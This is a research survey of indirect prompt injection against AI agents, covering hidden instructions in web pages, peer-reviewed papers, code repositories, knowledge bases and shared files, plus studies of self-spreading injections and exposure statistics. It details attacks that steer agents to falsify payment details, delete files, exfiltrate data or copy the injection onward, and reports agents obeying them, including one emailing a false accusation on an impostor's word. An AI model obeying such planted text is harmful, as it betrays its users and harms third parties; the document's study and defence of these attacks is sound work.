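Barracuda gave several other real-world examples, including an invoice email with instructions for the assistant to add a false notice of changed payment details to its summary, and a CV with a request for screening software to give it the highest score. It didn't say how widespread the phishing campaign was or name anyone who had lost money. An attacker has to send such an email to each mailbox, whereas a single web page can reach many agents.

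### Documented victims and losses

These companies' findings, as published or reported in the press, don't identify any person or organization that lost money, data or files because an agent obeyed a planted instruction. The payments in Zscaler's research were made in its own tests. The other reports document attempts, some clearly criminal, but don't show that any succeeded.

Some secondary accounts claim more than the original reports. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) states that the two campaigns Zscaler reported caused financial losses. Zscaler's summary describes attempts, and Mascellino's account mentions no losses outside the tests. AI News wrote that public web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' agents and attributed the warning to Google. Google had reported planted text and judged most of it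 unsophisticated.

At least one harmless instruction appears to have worked. According to Firecrawl, a company that sells web-reading tools for agents, someone hid a prompt in their LinkedIn profile and recruiters began addressing them in a comical way. Software probably wrote the recruiters' messages after reading the profile. Such cases become public because the person who planted the instruction sees the result and enjoys sharing it, whereas a thief would keep quiet.

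The absence of known victims is weak evidence that there are none. Researchers who crawl the web can see a planted instruction but not the agents that later read it. Users may never learn why an assistant recommended a product, and a company might not investigate a $3 charge. Businesses that run agents can find out more easily because they can record which pages an agent opened and what it did next. Comparing those records with the pages that security teams have identified would show how many agents encountered a planted instruction and how many followed it.

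## Instructions in papers, repositories and shared files

A web page's owner can change or delete it at its one address, but people download documents, attach them to emails and save them in company folders, and archives and search tools keep their own copies. An instruction planted in a report can therefore reach agents years later, inside organizations whose networks the attacker could never enter, and nobody can recall every copy. The instruction can also affect an agent long after the agent reads it. Chu describes a document, retrieved in a routine web search, that corrupts an agent's long-term memory and changes its behavior weeks later in an unrelated session. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey measures attacks that work this slowly.

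Some people have to open documents from authors they have no reason to trust. In *prompt injection*, a collection of Techdirt posts, Masnick and Moody report that a plaintiff without a lawyer hid instructions for AI tools in court filings and hid more after being caught. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge, had warned a year earlier that one side in a case could guide the court's summarizing software without the judge seeing how.

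Academic peer review is the best-documented case. A journal or conference sends each paper to several researchers, who recommend whether to publish it. If they give the file to a language model, one sentence planted in the paper can influence several reviews that are supposed to be independent.

### Hidden requests for praise

In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 preprints, papers posted online before peer review, contained hidden instructions asking AI tools for favorable reviews. They came from 14 institutions in eight countries and were mostly in computer science, according to *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments* (Crouse, 2025). All were on the preprint server arXiv. Zhicheng Lin's *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports 18 such preprints there and none on four other preprint servers. Like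 the web crawls, Lin's search relied on typical phrases.

Some authors told Nikkei that the hidden prompts were a countermeasure against lazy reviewers, according to heise online's *Give only positive reviews*. Lin thought prompts that consistently asked for a positive verdict looked more like attempts to influence the review. An author who only wanted to catch a reviewer using a model could have asked it for an odd word instead of a good score. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the machine-learning conference ICLR now classifies hidden instructions to models as research misconduct.

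By November 2026, a journal had published an article containing a hidden prompt. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis retracted the article from a biomechanics journal. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reports that the authors confirmed adding the prompt to a revised version of their manuscript.

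Nick Brown, a researcher who looks for misconduct in papers, found another request hidden in a figure of a preprint. The journal version didn't contain it. Anyone who checked only that version would have missed the request, but agents reading the preprint would still have received it.

### How much the requests change a model's review

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. Each model reviewed the papers without planted text, with a planted request for high scores and with a planted request for low ones. The table shows how often the models rated a paper as at least a borderline acceptance. Human reviewers did so 43% of the time.

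| Model | Request for low scores | No planted text | Request for high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 54% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0% | 94% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 94% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| Ministral 8B | 42% | 89% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 47% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13% | 14% | 17% |
| Qwen3 32B | 17% | 12% | 14% |
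| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 5% | 6% | 5% |

The effect of asking for praise is clearest in GPT-5 mini, because most of the other models that reacted already accepted nearly every paper, which left little room for improvement. The requests for low scores better show how much control the planted text had, since five models went from accepting most papers to accepting none.

Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly reacted to the injected instructions, but between 56% and 70% of their ratings were numbers that don't exist on ICLR's form, such as 4. Keuper suggests that a model's ability to follow instructions precisely may also make it easier to manipulate. Like the weaker web agents that Evtimov and colleagues tested, these models may have been safe only because they performed poorly.

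In this experiment, the models received the planted sentence along with the paper's extracted text. Keuper separately tested whether a sentence invisible to people would reach a model through an uploaded file. ChatGPT's file reader passed it on, but Google's Gemini web service did not, apparently because it works from an image of the page. If two reviewers uploaded the same file to different services, only one of their models might receive the instruction.

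Other experiments found much smaller effects, partly because the models already gave high ratings. In *Publish to Perish* (2025), GPT-4o gave two papers that ICLR had rejected average ratings of 8.3 and 8 without any hidden text. It also did not follow a hidden request to leave out their weaknesses. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a similar request raised the average rating of 1,441 papers by about 0.35 points, to 7.21.

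Li and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the effect only on papers that a model had rated below 8 without hidden text. They tested 12 models on 898 papers. Hidden instructions often raised weak papers to ratings typical of accepted ones, but the effect varied sharply between model families. Not all models were lenient. GPT-5.4 rated ICLR papers about half a point lower than human reviewers did.

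In medicine, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, asked four commercial models whether to accept each of 180 manuscripts, then hid a request for the opposite recommendation in the file and asked again. The models switched in 84% of 720 trials, ranging from 57% for Claude Opus 4 to 100% for DeepSeek-V3. Telling the models to disregard any recommendation in the manuscript lowered the overall rate to 77%. With this warning, DeepSeek-V3 still switched in 99% of manuscripts, although it pointed out the hidden text in 61%.

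These averages come mostly from trials in which the hidden text asked for rejection, a request authors have no reason to hide in their own papers. The models had accepted most manuscripts at first, so 643 of the 720 trials tested whether they would turn an acceptance into a rejection. In the other 77, the hidden request turned 58 rejections into acceptances, but only 31 when the researchers had warned the model. The warning may therefore work better against self-promotion than the overall figures suggest, although 77 trials is a small sample. Tomazini and colleagues also didn't have the models judge the same manuscript twice without hidden text, so some of the switches may be due to chance.

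A hidden recommendation can also make a model worse at finding mistakes. Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, gave three small, older models deliberately flawed versions of a urology paper. With hidden praise in the file, the share of reviews that identified all the flaws fell from 18.9% to 8.5%. An editor who ignored the model's verdict and read only its criticisms would still have been misled.

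Authors can influence a model without giving it any instructions. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), an overview, describes an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. Removing all hidden text from submissions would not prevent this.

### How ICML 2026 caught reviewers using AI

The organizers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used the same technique to check on reviewers. The 2026 conference had 24,661 submissions and two rules for reviewing them. One rule banned the use of language models, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their own writing. Every reviewer under the ban had chosen it or agreed to follow either rule.

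Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how they enforced the ban. For each paper, they picked two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the paper's file telling any model that reviewed it to use both. If both phrases appeared in the review, the reviewer had almost certainly given the paper to a model. This was indirect prompt injection, because the organizers had no authority over the reviewers' AI tools.

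The organizers found 795 such reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. Of these, 398 were reviewing because they had submitted papers of their own, and the organizers rejected those 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. They also deleted all 795 reviews and removed 51 reviewers because more than half of each one's reviews had failed the test.

An innocent author could lose a paper over a false accusation, so the organizers needed a test that almost never produced one. They adapted a method from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). A detector that looks for a typical AI writing style will repeatedly flag anyone who naturally writes that way. Random phrases avoid this because the organizers choose them without regard to how anyone writes.

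A rough calculation shows why errors are so unlikely. Suppose that a review written by a person happens to contain k of the N phrases in the dictionary. The probability that both of the paper's phrases are among them is about (k/N)². For R reviews, the probability of even one false match is then at most about

R × (k/N)².

With N = 170,000, R = 53,000 reviews under the ban and an illustrative k = 7, this comes to about 0.00009. The organizers put the probability of wrongly flagging at least one of these reviews at 0.0001. They also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only reporting it.

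The test was much less reliable at catching everyone who broke the rule. Models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time in most of the organizers' trials, but a reviewer could evade the test by discovering the instruction or rewriting the model's text. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they may have caught only the most careless cases. A survey in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they missed many. Of the respondents who reviewed under the ban, 22.5% admitted using a language model, even though the survey excluded reviewers already caught. The test had flagged about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban. Some of the admitted uses, such as polishing a finished review, may not have involved giving the paper to a model, in which case the test could not have detected them.

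Kim and colleagues also report that the test flagged about 2.9% of roughly 34,000 reviews by people who could use AI for limited purposes, though the organizers took no action over these. Together with the 795 reviews under the ban, this makes about 1,800 cases in which a model in ordinary use apparently followed an instruction that its user had not given. The ICML organizers could count these cases because they had both the altered files and the resulting reviews, while web crawls offer no comparable count. The organizers still can't calculate how often models obeyed, because they don't know how many reviewers gave the files to a model. Their instruction, unlike a demand to steal data, was also easy to follow without spoiling the review.

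### Objections to the hidden test

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, used hidden instructions for its 2026 reviews and was publicly criticized. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer argues that treating reviewers as suspects damages the trust that reviewing depends on. He also says he initially rejected a paper because he found the hidden text and assumed its authors had put it there. He withdrew the objection after finding similar text in a second paper and reading about the test online.

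Other reviewers may have made the same mistake without discovering it. The NeurIPS committee told The Transmitter that it tells anyone who reports the text not to penalize the paper, but this protects authors only if the reviewer reports it. Announcing the test to everyone would prevent the confusion but make the test easier to evade. NeurIPS declined to discuss its instructions in detail for this reason, so outsiders can't tell whether it protects authors against false accusations as well as ICML does.

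Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called hidden prompts a poor mechanism that leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, replied that the technique was feasible and that researchers overwhelmingly supported it. He said people were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI-generated text without any effort.

The ban made AI-written text less common in reviews but had almost no effect on the acceptance rate. Kim and colleagues took papers whose authors would have accepted either rule and randomly moved some of them to reviewers under the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of these papers, compared with 26.5% of those that stayed under the looser rule. Many reviewers didn't comply with the ban, so this comparison can't show what reviewing without AI would achieve.

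### A sixth problem on a five-problem quiz

The reviewers caught at ICML had submitted the planted phrases under their own names, presumably because the phrases looked normal. In a small experiment from November 2026, described in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) asked two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, to prepare an answer sheet for an algebra quiz. The printed page had five problems and an optional challenge, but one version of the file also contained a sixth problem that people could not see. Both assistants solved the hidden problem correctly, which shows how obeying hidden text can look like thorough work.

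Both assistants ignored the file's hidden requests to identify themselves and to produce a cryptographic signature, and Codex wrote that it was treating notes addressed to AI as content, not instructions. Both answered the hidden sixth problem but mentioned that it was missing from the visible quiz. They apparently recognized orders aimed at an AI but took one more equation to be part of the homework. The extra answer did no harm here, and a teacher who read the assistants' note about it would have known where it came from. In other work, the same behavior could let a stranger add an item to a contract review or an expense to a reimbursement. Howard ran each assistant only once on each version, so the results show that this can happen but not how often.

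### Code repositories, packages and agent skills

Programmers share files on a much larger scale than reviewers do. A public repository holds a project's code, documentation and notes for contributors, and everyone who works on the project keeps a copy. An agent that helps with the code may read any of these files. As in Ghostcommit, one accepted change can deliver an instruction to every contributor's agent. Even if the maintainers later delete the instruction, it remains in older versions and in copies that other people develop as separate projects.

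Packages, which are bundles of code that other programs reuse, spread further because installing one often brings in many more that the programmer never chose. When something breaks, a coding agent may look for the cause in the package's documentation, which normally contains instructions. Tools for agents create a similar risk. Chu notes that a malicious tool provider can hide instructions in a tool's description, which an agent reads to learn what the tool does. The agent can then leak data even though the tool looks legitimate.

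A registry of agent skills is a public catalogue of written procedures, such as how to prepare a tax form or test a website. Users add a skill because they want their agent to follow it. A malicious skill therefore needs no disguise once the agent has loaded it, and even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would follow it. The user's best chance to stop the attack is before adding the skill, when deciding whether to trust its author.

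In July 2025, an intruder changed the public code of Amazon Q Developer's extension for the Visual Studio Code editor, adding an instruction for the coding assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon then distributed the change to users in an official release. Amazon Web Services reported that the intruder got in through an access token with excessive permissions, that an error in the added code kept it from running, and that no customer's resources were affected.

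The extension had more than 900,000 cumulative installations at the time, which indicates the attack's possible reach but not how many people received the altered version. The planted text was part of the assistant's own software, so teaching the model to distrust web pages and documents would not have stopped it. A programming mistake by the intruder prevented harm to users.

### False documents in a shared knowledge base

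Many organizations store manuals, reports and past correspondence in a knowledge base that all their agents can search. When someone asks a question, software selects the few passages that match it best and adds them to the model's context. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A planted document can affect everyone who asks about its subject, even if none of them opens it.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, tested how many planted texts an attacker would need. They added five texts for each targeted question to three databases of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts, and the models gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. The size of the database offered little protection because a model sees only the passages retrieved for it. In the main tests, the software retrieved five passages per question, so the planted texts could fill all five places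 and leave no genuine passage to contradict them. The planted texts worked mainly by stating falsehoods, like the invented product recall on the recipe page.

The result applies only to questions chosen in advance. The researchers wrote separate texts for each question, so corrupting the answers to 1,000 unrelated questions would take about 5,000 texts. The questions also had short factual answers, which are easier to replace than a judgment based on many sources. The researchers put the texts into the databases themselves. An outsider could try to edit them into a public encyclopedia, but to get them into a company's private files, the outsider would need access or an employee willing to save them there.

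## Artifacts that make their readers pass them on

A false document in a company's knowledge base can mislead everyone who searches it, but the attack reaches only those who read that document. It can go further when an agent that has read the document writes something other agents will read, such as an email, a report or a post. If the injection is self-spreading, like the one that Greshake and colleagues' mock mail assistant forwarded, each copy can reach readers who would never have come across the original.

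The number of affected agents grows if each agent that takes up such an injection passes it to more than one other agent on average. If the average is below one, the injection dies out. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number.

### A million agents exchanging pictures

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of spread with an equation and compares it with a simulation. The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model that is now several generations old, so the success rates are mostly of historical interest. The equation still helps explain why some injections spread and others disappear.

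In each round, the simulation paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose a picture from its album and asked a question about it. The other answered and added the picture to its own album. An album usually held ten pictures, and the oldest dropped out when a new one arrived. The attacker's picture contained an adversarial perturbation that tended to make agents choose it from the album and then made both agents in the pair produce a harmful text the attacker had selected.

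Let c be the share of agents carrying the picture, β the chance that a carrier passes it on in a chat, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in any one round. Then

dc/dt = βc(1−c)/2 − γc.

The first term represents new carriers. The agent choosing the picture is a carrier with probability c, and its partner is not yet a carrier with probability 1−c, so the picture can spread in a share c(1−c) of the chats. It does spread in a fraction β of those chats. The term is divided by two because there are half as many chats as agents. The second term represents carriers that lose the picture.

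Taking out the common factor c gives

dc/dt = c[β(1−c)/2 − γ].

If β ≤ 2γ, the bracket is negative whenever any agent carries the picture, so the share falls to zero however many agents start with it. If β > 2γ, the share grows while carriers are rare. Growth slows as carriers more often meet agents that already have the picture, and stops when the bracket reaches zero, at c = 1 − 2γ/β.

The reproduction number gives the same threshold. A carrier chooses the picture in half of its chats and keeps it for 1/γ rounds on average. While carriers are rare, each therefore passes the picture to about β/(2γ) others, which is more than one only if β > 2γ.

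Suppose β = 0.6. If carriers lose the picture with probability γ = 0.2 per round, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 0.4/0.6, or one third. At that level, one agent in 15 picks up the picture in each round and one in 15 loses it. If γ rises to 0.3, then 2γ equals β and the picture disappears, but slowly, because this is exactly the threshold. A share of one third takes 90 rounds to fall to about 3%. Gu and colleagues proposed β ≤ 2γ as a goal for defenders but left open how to reach it in practice.

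Above the threshold, growth is exponential at first, so a much larger population delays the attack only a little. If carriers always pass the picture on and never lose it, reaching a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than reaching a million. An attacker who deceived one agent per round would need a billion rounds.

### What the simulation assumed

Gu and colleagues simulated one million LLaVA-1.5 agents, and nearly all were infected after 27 to 31 rounds. They counted an agent as infected only if it carried the picture and produced the harmful text exactly. In their summary, they write that a single agent carried the picture at the start, but in their account of the experiment, they write that they gave it to 1,024 agents to save computation. By their own formula, starting from one agent would have taken at least 14 more rounds, which is still fast.

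The speed also depends on the simulation's assumptions. All the agents ran on the same model, and the simulation paired them at random. They exchanged a picture in every round, and it passed between them unchanged. Real assistants run on different models, mostly exchange material with the same few contacts, and may go days without sending a picture. Websites and apps also recompress images.

Gu and colleagues relaxed two of the assumptions, but not the random pairing, in tests with 256 agents. In one test, half the agents ran on LLaVA-1.5 and half on InstructBLIP, and almost all of both kinds were eventually infected. But the researchers had prepared the picture for both models, so this doesn't show that the picture would work on a model they hadn't anticipated. In the other test, the software randomly resized, mirrored or compressed the pictures. Infection still reached about 90%, but the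 researchers had prepared the picture for these changes and altered it more heavily than usual.

Shorter albums slowed the spread because the picture dropped out sooner, which corresponds to a higher γ. When albums held only two pictures, 44% to 56% of agents were infected in the sixteenth round, compared with 78% to 90% when albums held ten.

Some attacks failed when the researchers allowed only very slight changes to the picture. The picture still spread quickly from album to album, but many agents carrying it no longer produced the exact harmful text. An artifact can therefore spread widely without doing what the attacker wants. Written instructions, whether in a picture or in ordinary text, infected no agents. Recent research on self-spreading injections uses newer models and mostly relies on plain language.

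### Email assistants

Email suits a self-spreading injection better than random chats do, because assistants both read and write messages. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated a worm for email assistants in research published in 2025. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a later study of self-spreading attacks, describes how the worm spread. The assistants drafted outgoing mail with retrieval-augmented generation, using a searchable store of incoming mail. A planted message could enter an assistant's context when the user was writing about something else, and the assistant could copy it into the new email, which the recipient's assistant would then store.

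The worm can keep spreading only if the software retrieves the planted message for a later draft and the assistant reproduces it. A stored message that is never used does no harm. Cohen and colleagues separated the copying from the accompanying harmful action, but they tested only a few such actions.

### Assistants connected only by their users' files

*Share-Borne AI Virus*, from September 2026, examined assistants connected less directly, through files their users passed to one another. Each simulated person had an assistant with its own private memory, and the assistants couldn't message each other. They read, wrote and edited files only when their users asked. For example, Alice's assistant might summarize a report and later write a handoff note, which Bob would then give to his own assistant.

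For an injection to travel this way, the first assistant must save to its memory both the planted goal and the instruction to pass it on. When its user later asks for an unrelated document, it must write both into that document. Another assistant must then read the document and save them too. Each transfer counts as one hop, starting with the assistant that reads the original planted file.

The researchers built 36 test scenarios with three to 12 people each, set in places such as a software team, a healthcare office and a household. Each scenario began with the injection in one file. The attacker's goals ranged from a false preference for a soft drink brand to running software chosen by the attacker. All the assistants in a scenario used the same model and ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal assistants. The researchers ran every scenario twice with each of four models.

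| Model | Assistants that took up the goal | Runs reaching hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 57% | 40% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 67% | 61% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 92% | 88% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 93% | 93% | 76% |

The original file nearly always affected at least one assistant, so the models differed mainly in how far the attack spread from there. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, most chains stopped only because the simulation ended or no unaffected assistants remained. Allowing for this, the researchers estimated that a DeepSeek-V4-Pro chain had a 98% chance of continuing after each hop, compared with 93% for GPT-OSS-120B, 84% for Kimi-K2.6 and 71% for GPT-5.6 Luna. At 71%, about half of the remaining chains end every two hops.

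These results depended on an outside service controlled by the attacker. The planted text directed assistants to send new documents to this service, which restored a clean copy of the injection and returned the file. Nearly all the affected assistants complied, which also gave the attacker their users' documents. This version of the attack would have failed against an assistant that couldn't contact unknown services.

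The researchers also tested an injection that assistants had to reproduce without help, using a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The injection got into at least one assistant's memory in 38% of runs, reached a second hop in 30%, a third in 12% and a fourth in 5%. The two versions aren't directly comparable because the researchers spent less effort on the unaided attack and counted an assistant as affected only if it kept both the goal and the instruction to pass it on.

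### Where the chains stopped

Assistants that read a file carrying the injection usually adopted its goal, in 69% of such readings with GPT-5.6 Luna and in all of them with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But only 18% to 55% of the files that unaffected assistants read carried the injection, depending on the model. It was lost mostly when an affected assistant left it out of a new document. In the unaided attack, assistants with the injection in memory omitted it from 32% of their documents at the first hop and from about 65% at the next two. The surviving copies were mostly intact, so omission stopped more chains than gradual distortion did.

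Dangerous goals spread less well than the general mix, which was mostly harmless preferences and false beliefs. When the researchers replaced every goal with one to weaken security, steal data or falsify records, the share of runs reaching hop 4 fell from 24% to 8% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 76% to 39% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These figures come from one run of each scenario instead of two.

In three larger simulations, each with 30 people and three planted files, the injection reached 60% to 80% of assistants with GPT-5.6 Luna, 77% to 97% with Kimi-K2.6 and at least 90% with the other two models. The longest chains reached eight hops. The number of affected assistants grew at a nearly constant rate of about one every two time steps, because the spread depended on how often people exchanged files. In *Agent Smith*, where the injection spread through pictures, the growth was exponential.

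Spread was also uneven. Assistants affected early in a simulation passed the injection to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, but 53% of affected assistants passed it to none. The most prolific fifth accounted for 69% of transmissions. In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single document kept affecting new readers for 41 time steps, and 22 of the run's 30 infections could be traced to it. An equation based on random pairing would not capture this, since it treats every carrier as equally likely to pass the injection on.

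An injection stored in documents can also outlast an assistant's recovery. An agent in *Agent Smith* that lost the picture could get it back only from another carrier, but in the file-sharing simulations, an injection could remain in documents while no assistant was acting on it. One chain showed no new infections for 23 time steps and then resumed. In another run, one assistant read a planted file without adopting the goal, but three others adopted it after reading the same file later. Clearing one assistant's memory therefore gives only temporary protection if its user still receives the affected files.

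The researchers developed the injection separately for each model by testing and revising it. This took 109 test runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped after 571 runs on Grok 4.6, a stronger model, because of the cost. At that point, about 20% of runs were reaching a second hop. This is some evidence that better models are harder to attack this way, though it doesn't show that they are immune.

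As in the million-agent simulation, all the assistants in a scenario ran on one model, and the injection had been tuned to it. A real office may use several models, and the results don't show how far an injection tuned to one would spread if half the assistants ran on another.

### Injections on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit on which only AI agents have accounts, opened in January 2026. It looked ideal for a self-spreading injection because agents there read each other's posts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that a single malicious injection could spread through the whole system. Several research groups have since counted suspicious posts on the site, but it is harder to find out what agents did after reading them.

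*Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) covers 19,802 Moltbook posts collected over about 72 hours from 28 to 31 January, nearly half of all posts on the site at the time. Riegler and Gautam found instructions aimed at AI readers in 506 of them (2.6%). One account wrote 60 of these 506 posts, 59 of which were duplicates, and mostly asked other agents to upvote posts and follow accounts.

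Other counts are higher because they cover more kinds of content. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) classified 12.8% of 370,737 posts from the site's first 12 days as adversarial. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found language that could prompt other agents to act in 18.4% of 39,026 posts. Much of this language may not be malicious, since an agent that explains how to install a program also tells its readers what to do.

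Riegler and Gautam conclude that manipulation between agents is effective, but they didn't measure whether any agent obeyed. A post's upvotes don't show whether agents obeyed it, because they may come from agents that liked the post or from vote manipulation. People also played a part. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says the manipulative behavior was "not something the agents came up with on their own", but something they had been instructed to do.

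Conversations on Moltbook may also have been poorly suited to long chains. *Interaction Theater* (2026) examined 3.5 million comments from the site's first three weeks and found that 95% replied to the original post and only 5% to another comment. An injection in a popular post would therefore work much like a broadcast, reaching many readers once, and would spread further only if those readers copied it into their own posts.

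About a third of the posts in *Behind the Prompt* had the same title and text as another post. A self-spreading injection would leave duplicates like these, but so does ordinary spam. The 59 duplicates that Riegler and Gautam describe came from a single account, which suggests repeated posting rather than spread between agents. To distinguish a self-spreading injection from spam, a researcher would have to show that an agent read the injection before posting the copy.

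Experiments with social posts have been less successful than those with files. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, Wu and colleagues tested in 2026 whether an injection could travel between coding agents through social posts, but it did not reach a second hop.

### An agent that refused to post a malicious broadcast

*Agents of Chaos* describes a direct attempt to make an agent spread an injection. Twenty researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and almost unrestricted control of their own virtual machines. The agents ran on OpenClaw with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the open model Kimi K2.5.

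A researcher asked someone else's agent to publish a fake system announcement on Moltbook. The announcement contained encoded instructions for other agents to send their identifiers to an outside email address and to post false news that the site was about to erase its data. The agent decoded the text, described it as an attempt to steal data and amplify harm, and refused to post it. The researcher then supplied similar instructions in a picture. The agent read them, recognized a variant of the same attack and refused again.

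In a later test at the same laboratory, a researcher impersonated the owner of an agent called Ash and reported an emergency, claiming that a named person was threatening to harm the owner and others. The impostor told Ash to warn all its email contacts and to ask other agents to write about the threat on Moltbook. Ash sent the emails, and within minutes several recipients were asking about the accusation. Ash could not post on Moltbook itself because the site had suspended its account for an unrelated reason.

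The false accusation got further than the fake announcement, even though the accusation contained no hidden or encoded text. Ash treated the request as its owner's and the danger as real, and warning people would have been reasonable if both had been true. A false statement can therefore spread through agents just as an instruction can. The two cases are single attempts under different conditions, so they don't show which kind of message usually spreads better.

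Agents can also pass on warnings through the same connections that could carry an injection. A researcher separately asked two of the agents to move a file, and one refused while the other agreed. After both had described their day in a shared channel, the agent that had refused warned the other that the request followed a suspicious pattern, and they agreed to be more careful. Nobody had told them to compare the requests.

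### Cases outside tests

As of late September 2026, there appears to be no published report of a self-spreading injection outside tests. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its models could be made to copy injections into their output. It had found no sign of such attacks outside its training environments, including in real security incidents, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) also reports that OpenAI saw no effects beyond simulated tool calls.

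OpenAI found the injections in June with GPT-Red, an automated system that searches for attacks so that the company can train its models against them. In the examples, attacks through email and files worked on a model based on GPT-5.4-mini, and one through messages on the workplace chat service Slack worked on GPT-5.5. CBINEWS reports that OpenAI had made self-copying one of the search's goals. The results therefore show that these models could be led to reproduce an injection, but not that a self-copying injection would arise by accident.

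*Share-Borne AI Virus* cites OpenAI's findings and the 506 posts on Moltbook as evidence that self-spreading injections are no longer only a research topic. Neither shows that such an injection has spread among real users, because OpenAI's examples come from training and the Moltbook count covers injections in general, many of which only asked for votes and followers.

The evidence may have changed since September. Mousicos (2026) reported in *AI Worms* on 19 October that Anthropic had identified AI worms as a new kind of cyber threat. Identifying a threat does not document an outbreak, which would require a record of at least one agent outside a test reading an injection, reproducing it and passing it to another agent that did the same.

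## How exposure grows with the number of agents

An injection that its readers don't copy can affect only the agents that read the original artifact. The expected number of agents that carry out the planted instruction is then a product of four terms:

E = N × r × p × a,

where N is the number of agents in use, r is the share of them that read the artifact, p is the share of readers that obey it and a is the share of obedient agents with permission to do what it asks.

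Suppose that 100,000 agents exist and 5% of them read a page with a planted instruction. Of these 5,000 agents, 30 follow the instruction if the compliance rate is 0.6%, and 210 do if it is 4.2%. If the instruction is to send the attacker a payment and a fifth of the compliant agents can make one, the attacker receives 6 or 42 payments. Khodayari and colleagues measured these two rates for closed models and small open models, respectively, in a test where models without tools summarized web pages, so the rates only illustrate the calculation.

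Each share must be a share of the agents that remain after the previous step. If companies give payment access mainly to agents that run on their best models, and those models obey injected instructions less often, then few of the agents that obey can pay. Multiplying by the share of all agents that have payment access would overstate the losses.

### Why the average can mislead

The expected number of 30 is an average over many possible artifacts, and a particular artifact may affect far more agents or none. If all 5,000 readers run on the same model, nearly all of them may respond to a text the same way, either ignoring it or obeying it. This is an example of correlated failure, in which many agents fail on the same artifact because they share a model, a tool or a source.

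Let ρ be the correlation between any two readers' responses. It is 0 if they respond independently and 1 if they always do the same thing. With n readers, the variance of the number that obey has two parts: n individual variances of p(1−p), and a covariance of ρp(1−p) for each of the n(n−1) ordered pairs of readers. Together they come to

np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)ρ],

which for 5,000 readers is 5,000p(1−p)(1 + 4,999ρ). The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically falls from its average.

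| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation at p = 0.6% (average 30) | Standard deviation at p = 4.2% (average 210) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 39 | 101 |
| 0.1 | 122 | 317 |
| 0.5 | 273 | 709 |
| 1 | 386 | 1,003 |

If the readers' responses are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), either all 5,000 readers obey or none do. At an obedience rate of 0.6%, there is a 0.6% chance that they all obey, and the average number who obey is still 30.

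Even a small correlation matters, because 5,000 agents form millions of pairs. For example, a correlation of 0.1 could arise if 17 out of 18 artifacts affected no agents and the other affected about 530. Someone who watched a dozen such artifacts would have about an even chance of seeing no agents affected, and might wrongly conclude that the agents were safe.

Correlation also affects whether the outcome becomes more predictable as the number of agents grows. Increasing the number of readers from 5,000 to 50,000 at p = 0.6% raises the average number of failures from 30 to 300. If the agents fail independently, the standard deviation rises only from 5 to 17, so it shrinks relative to the average. At ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation also rises tenfold, to about 1,220, so the outcome is no more predictable relative to its average.

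### Reading the same page again

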